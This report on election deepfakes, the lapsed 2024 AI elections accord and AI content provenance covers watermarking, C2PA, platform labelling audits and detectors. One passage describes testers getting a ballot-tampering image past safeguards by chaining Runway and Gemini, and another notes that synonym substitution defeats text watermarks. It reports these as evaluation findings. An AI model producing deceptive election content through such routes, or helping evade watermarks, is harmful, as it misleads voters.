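The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of any major election in 2024. Romania comes closest to a counterexample. According to Just Security, its Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled the presidential election over evidence of Russian interference. But the ruling did not measure how many votes the AI content changed.

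It is unclear whether the accord is the reason deepfakes had little apparent effect on the 2024 elections, because nobody can observe the same elections without it. Deceivers may have found ordinary editing good enough, or their fakes may have failed to persuade people. "No direct evidence" is also a weak finding, because researchers can rarely trace a vote to a particular video. The fakes that did circulate don't refute the accord either, because its signatories promised to reduce a risk and said plainly that no combination of tools could remove it. People could also make fakes with tools from companies that never signed.

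A fair test of the accord would need data on what share of the realistic content from signatories' models carried a mark before and after February 2024, and on how often platforms acted on the marks. The accord did not require anyone to publish either figure.

### No successor for the 2026 midterms

In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the future of AI and elections with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society. No joint successor to the accord appears to have covered the US midterm elections of November 2026.

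In March 2026 Senator Warner wrote to 17 companies, including Midjourney and xAI, which had not signed the accord in 2024. His letter, published in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), called C2PA and the accord imperfect but counted them among the few meaningful measures in place. He asked companies to combine content credentials with prominent visible watermarks and to adopt licence terms that would make resellers of a model apply both. These requests were more specific than the accord's text. In June, 24 civil society groups urged companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the 2024 measures for future elections, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which suggests that no renewed pledge was in force.

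Technology executives meeting at the White House on 29 September 2026 signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Beckedahl (2026), in *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert*, lists its promises as internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. His list does not include elections or content marking. Unlike the Munich accord, the White House accord includes an outside auditor, although the companies will set the standards among themselves.

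For the midterms, companies mostly made their own plans. OpenAI announced its plan in May, and it included watermarking, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared the statements available in June. OpenAI was using SynthID and C2PA, and Google applied SynthID across its generative products. Microsoft, the accord's most vocal defender in 2024, did not appear to have updated its commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy. In October, Democratic lawmakers accused technology firms of "backsliding", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. On election day, Newton (2026) described the developers' latest measure in *The frontier labs launch election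 war rooms*.

After reviewing companies' letters, the Brennan Center tested their products. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results. Between February and August, every AI tool that the team asked for deceptive election images, video or audio produced something convincing. Most chatbots then failed to identify the fakes as AI-made, including fakes they had generated themselves.

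The team repeated the image tests in October, with mixed results. ChatGPT now answered with cartoons. Meta AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on postal voting, now produced one with some garbled text. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, which fits the industry's general preference for hidden marks.

One of the tests shows that separate company policies can miss misuse that combines two companies' tools. The team asked Runway, an AI company that never signed the accord, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots. Runway produced the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The team then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back on request. The accord's fifth commitment, which expired with the others at the end of 2024, included sharing information about cases like this.

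## Which companies adopted the standards, and how often platforms show a label

Most companies that use C2PA or SynthID started before August 2026, when the EU and California began to require AI developers to mark their output. California's requirements for platforms and device makers have not taken effect, so anything those companies have done so far goes beyond what the state requires of them. But companies that acted in early 2026 could already know about the coming deadlines.

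### AI developers before August 2026

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and had used it to mark more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). Microsoft announced in 2023 that its image generators, including Bing Image Creator, would attach Content Credentials.

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, and later to those from its newer image generator and to videos from its Sora app. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company expanded these efforts in May 2026. It joined C2PA's conformance programme, which gives platforms more reason to trust OpenAI's manifests. It also added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which other companies' software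 uses to access its models, and opened a public page where anyone can check whether an image came from OpenAI. On 31 July, two days before the marking duties began, it extended SynthID and the checking page to audio.

OpenAI said it added the watermark because manifests are easily lost, and cited the AI Act only for its later work on text. The timing suggests the law also played some part in the earlier steps, but OpenAI had been signing images for two years by then.

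Meta has sat on C2PA's steering committee since 2024 but mostly uses other methods. Its image generator records an image's AI origin in an ordinary IPTC metadata field, without a signed manifest. Meta also has its own invisible watermark, Content Seal, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public broadcasters.

Katz (2026) reports in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* that Midjourney still embedded no manifest in August 2026 and had given no date for starting. Katz works for Encypher, which develops provenance technology and would gain from wider adoption, but anyone can check for a manifest by opening a Midjourney image in a validator.

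### What developers added once the duties applied

The law's effect is clearest for text, which only the EU duty covers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 mark their text from launch. The models use a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which slightly steers their choice of words, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). Claude also signs the media files it generates. Anthropic introduced the marks to comply with EU rules but applies them worldwide.

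Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who writes a statement and asks Claude only to tidy or translate it could get back a document with an AI mark.

OpenAI followed on 5 October, saying that it was extending its work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Its approach is narrower than Anthropic's. ChatGPT and Codex will mark text automatically only in the EU, while API customers anywhere can turn on marking for some models, where it is off by default. At first, only approved researchers and specialist organisations can use the detector. In OpenAI's tests on passages of 400 tokens (about 300 words), replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 17%. The detector may therefore identify an answer that is pasted unchanged, but it will rarely work when someone has tried to hide the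 source.

Mistral released a watermark, C2PA metadata and a public detection page on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period for existing systems ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is on by default in its assistant, Vibe, but that API customers must opt in. From August, Adobe's marketing tools for business customers attach C2PA metadata to AI content automatically and nobody can switch this off, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026).

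On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that Google was opening its SynthID Detector website to the public. California had by then required a free checking tool for two months, though people could already check Google's own content in its Gemini app. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the new site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Before this, anyone checking a picture had to use Gemini to look for Google's marks and OpenAI's page to look for OpenAI's.

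Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The terms also ban bulk checking by software, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The ban guards against the repeated queries that Young and colleagues warn about, but it also prevents platforms from using the site to screen uploads, so they need a separate arrangement with Google.

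### Cameras, phones and Apple's separate system

Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023. Sony and Canon followed, and Google added Content Credentials to its Pixel 10 phones in August 2025. Sony's system also records depth, which can reveal that someone photographed a flat screen. Nikon suspended its authenticity service in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an AI image.

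Apple has not adopted C2PA for its cameras. Apple (2026) introduced its own system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The user switches the camera to a special mode, in which the sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's software can alter it. The phone adds a time stamp obtained before the shot and another obtained afterwards, to show that the photo was taken between those times. If the user later needs proof, Apple's servers convert the signed data into a viewable picture and sign that too. Anyone can then compare this picture with the edited version.

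In a technical paper that month, Apple (2026) criticized systems based on C2PA for attaching provenance data after capture, and said that a failure anywhere in the later chain of edits can corrupt the record without the viewer noticing. It also objected that these systems can tie a picture to a particular device or person. All Reference Images have the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two of them came from one phone.

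Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls Apple's feature the most reliable method yet of showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory, who heads WITNESS and worked on C2PA's assessment of possible harms, is not an opponent of the standard, but notes that Apple's paper leaves open whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen.

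Apple is right that signing at the sensor closes a gap, as the Nikon forgery suggests. But Reference Image does less than C2PA, because it proves what the sensor captured but does not record who edited the picture or how. It works only with the main camera of two expensive phones. At launch, users in the EU could not take Reference Image pictures, and Apple did not offer the feature in China at all. California's 2028 rule requires provenance data by default, so the current feature probably would not satisfy it, because users must choose the mode.

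Apple relies on other companies' methods for AI edits. One of its engineers said in Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026) that the Photos app records these edits in IPTC metadata. Apple also promised to add Google's SynthID watermark to most edited images in a software update later in 2026, although it has rejected the C2PA approach for its cameras.

### What the platforms promised and what testers found

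Meta promised in February 2024 to help people know when photorealistic content was AI-made, and Google, which owns YouTube, promised that year to help people understand how content was made. LinkedIn and TikTok also announced in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Pinterest made a similar promise for images in April 2025.

TikTok announced on 10 July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee. It says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). That total includes labels that creators added themselves, and it doesn't show how many AI videos went unlabelled. Finding that out requires someone to post content they know is AI-made and count how many posts get a label.

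In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how often platforms label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

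The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) described a smaller test that also checked what happened to the manifest. Reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI and generative AI, and uploaded it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content". One video cannot show how often a platform labels AI content, but the loss of the manifest on all eight platforms is unlikely to be a coincidence.

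Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, though the two audits used slightly different mixes of content. Both used content from large developers that say they mark their output. Real feeds also contain pictures from generators that add no mark, which platforms probably detect less often.

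In the March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video, according to IPTC (2026). LinkedIn also recognised all of Google's content but none of Meta's, while Pinterest recognised Meta's but not Google's. If Indicator posted roughly equal amounts from the three developers, missing one developer's content completely would by itself explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%.

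### How a label gets lost on the way

A viewer sees an automatic label only if the generator attaches a signal, the signal survives the upload, and the platform reads it and displays the result.

If people post 100 AI pictures and each of the four steps works for 80% of the pictures that reach it, only about 41 end up with a label (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). The 80% figure is hypothetical, but the tests found failures at every step.

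| Step | Pictures left out of 100 | A real failure |
|---|---|---|
| The generator attaches a signal | 80 | In 2025 a version of Sora for software developers added no manifest, as The Washington Post found |
| The signal survives the upload | 64 | All eight platforms in the same test stripped the manifest |
| The platform reads the signal | 51 | Pinterest read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, according to IPTC |
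| The platform displays a label | 41 | YouTube put its notice in the description |

Making any one step work perfectly would raise the number of labeled pictures only from 41 to 51. Every step would have to work about 97% of the time for 90 of the 100 pictures to get a label. So a company can truthfully report that it has done its part while viewers still see few labels.

In practice, the failures are less random than in the example. A platform tends to recognise nearly all of one generator's output and none of another's, depending on whether the platform and generator use compatible signals. Instagram seems to look for the IPTC metadata field but not for C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn does the reverse. OpenAI and Google both write manifests, but they follow different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software could not handle Google's more complex manifests. IPTC recommends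 that generators use both its metadata field and a manifest. It has a stake in this advice because it maintains the vocabulary that both methods use, but adding a second field is an easy fix.

A platform that strips the manifest can still show a label if it reads the manifest first. YouTube may have done this with the Sora video. Viewers then see only the platform's short notice, and a journalist who downloads the clip cannot inspect the manifest.

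Watermarks should help at the second step, but neither of Indicator's audits measured the effect, because OpenAI added SynthID to its images two months after the second one. Platforms would still need access to a detector and a reason to run it on every upload.

### Unwilling or not ready?

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act and sits on the EU's working group on AI transparency, told Indicator that the March audit's results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris thinks consistent labelling takes coordination that platforms seem unwilling or unable to undertake.

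The companies mostly say they need more time. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption "will take time" and that Content Credentials are only one part of its strategy. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about Indicator's first audit, but they did not dispute its findings and said labelling would improve. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

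Parsons's account weakens the plea for more time, because a platform that already reads the data has done most of the technical work. The perfect score for OpenAI's content on three platforms weakens it too. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will to make it a priority.

The same score suggests that Harris's verdict is too sweeping. LinkedIn promised to label AI content and, though no law required it to, labelled everything from two of the three developers. The mismatch between Google's and OpenAI's manifests was a real technical problem, but both companies sit on the standard's steering committee and were well placed to fix it. Meta is much harder to excuse. Two years after its promise, it was not attaching manifests to its own images, Instagram apparently did not read anyone else's, and its labelling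 rate had not improved since October.

### The missing detectors of August 2026

Both label audits tested voluntary promises, but in August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS tested the free public detectors that California law already required large AI providers to offer. They chose thirteen companies whose estimated traffic exceeded the threshold then in force in California, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice generator ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno.

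They found detectors for six of the thirteen and ran 243 tests. Only one of the six detectors correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator. The task was easy in one respect, because each company was looking for a mark it had designed or chosen. Altered images can be harder to identify. According to EBU, Reuters had found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

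Indicator published its count on 12 August, ten days after the duty began, so some of the seven other companies may just have been late. But companies had known of the duty for almost two years. A company that missed the date also faced little immediate risk, because only public authorities can enforce the law and users cannot sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Mistral, one of the thirteen, announced its public detection page four months after California's duty took effect.
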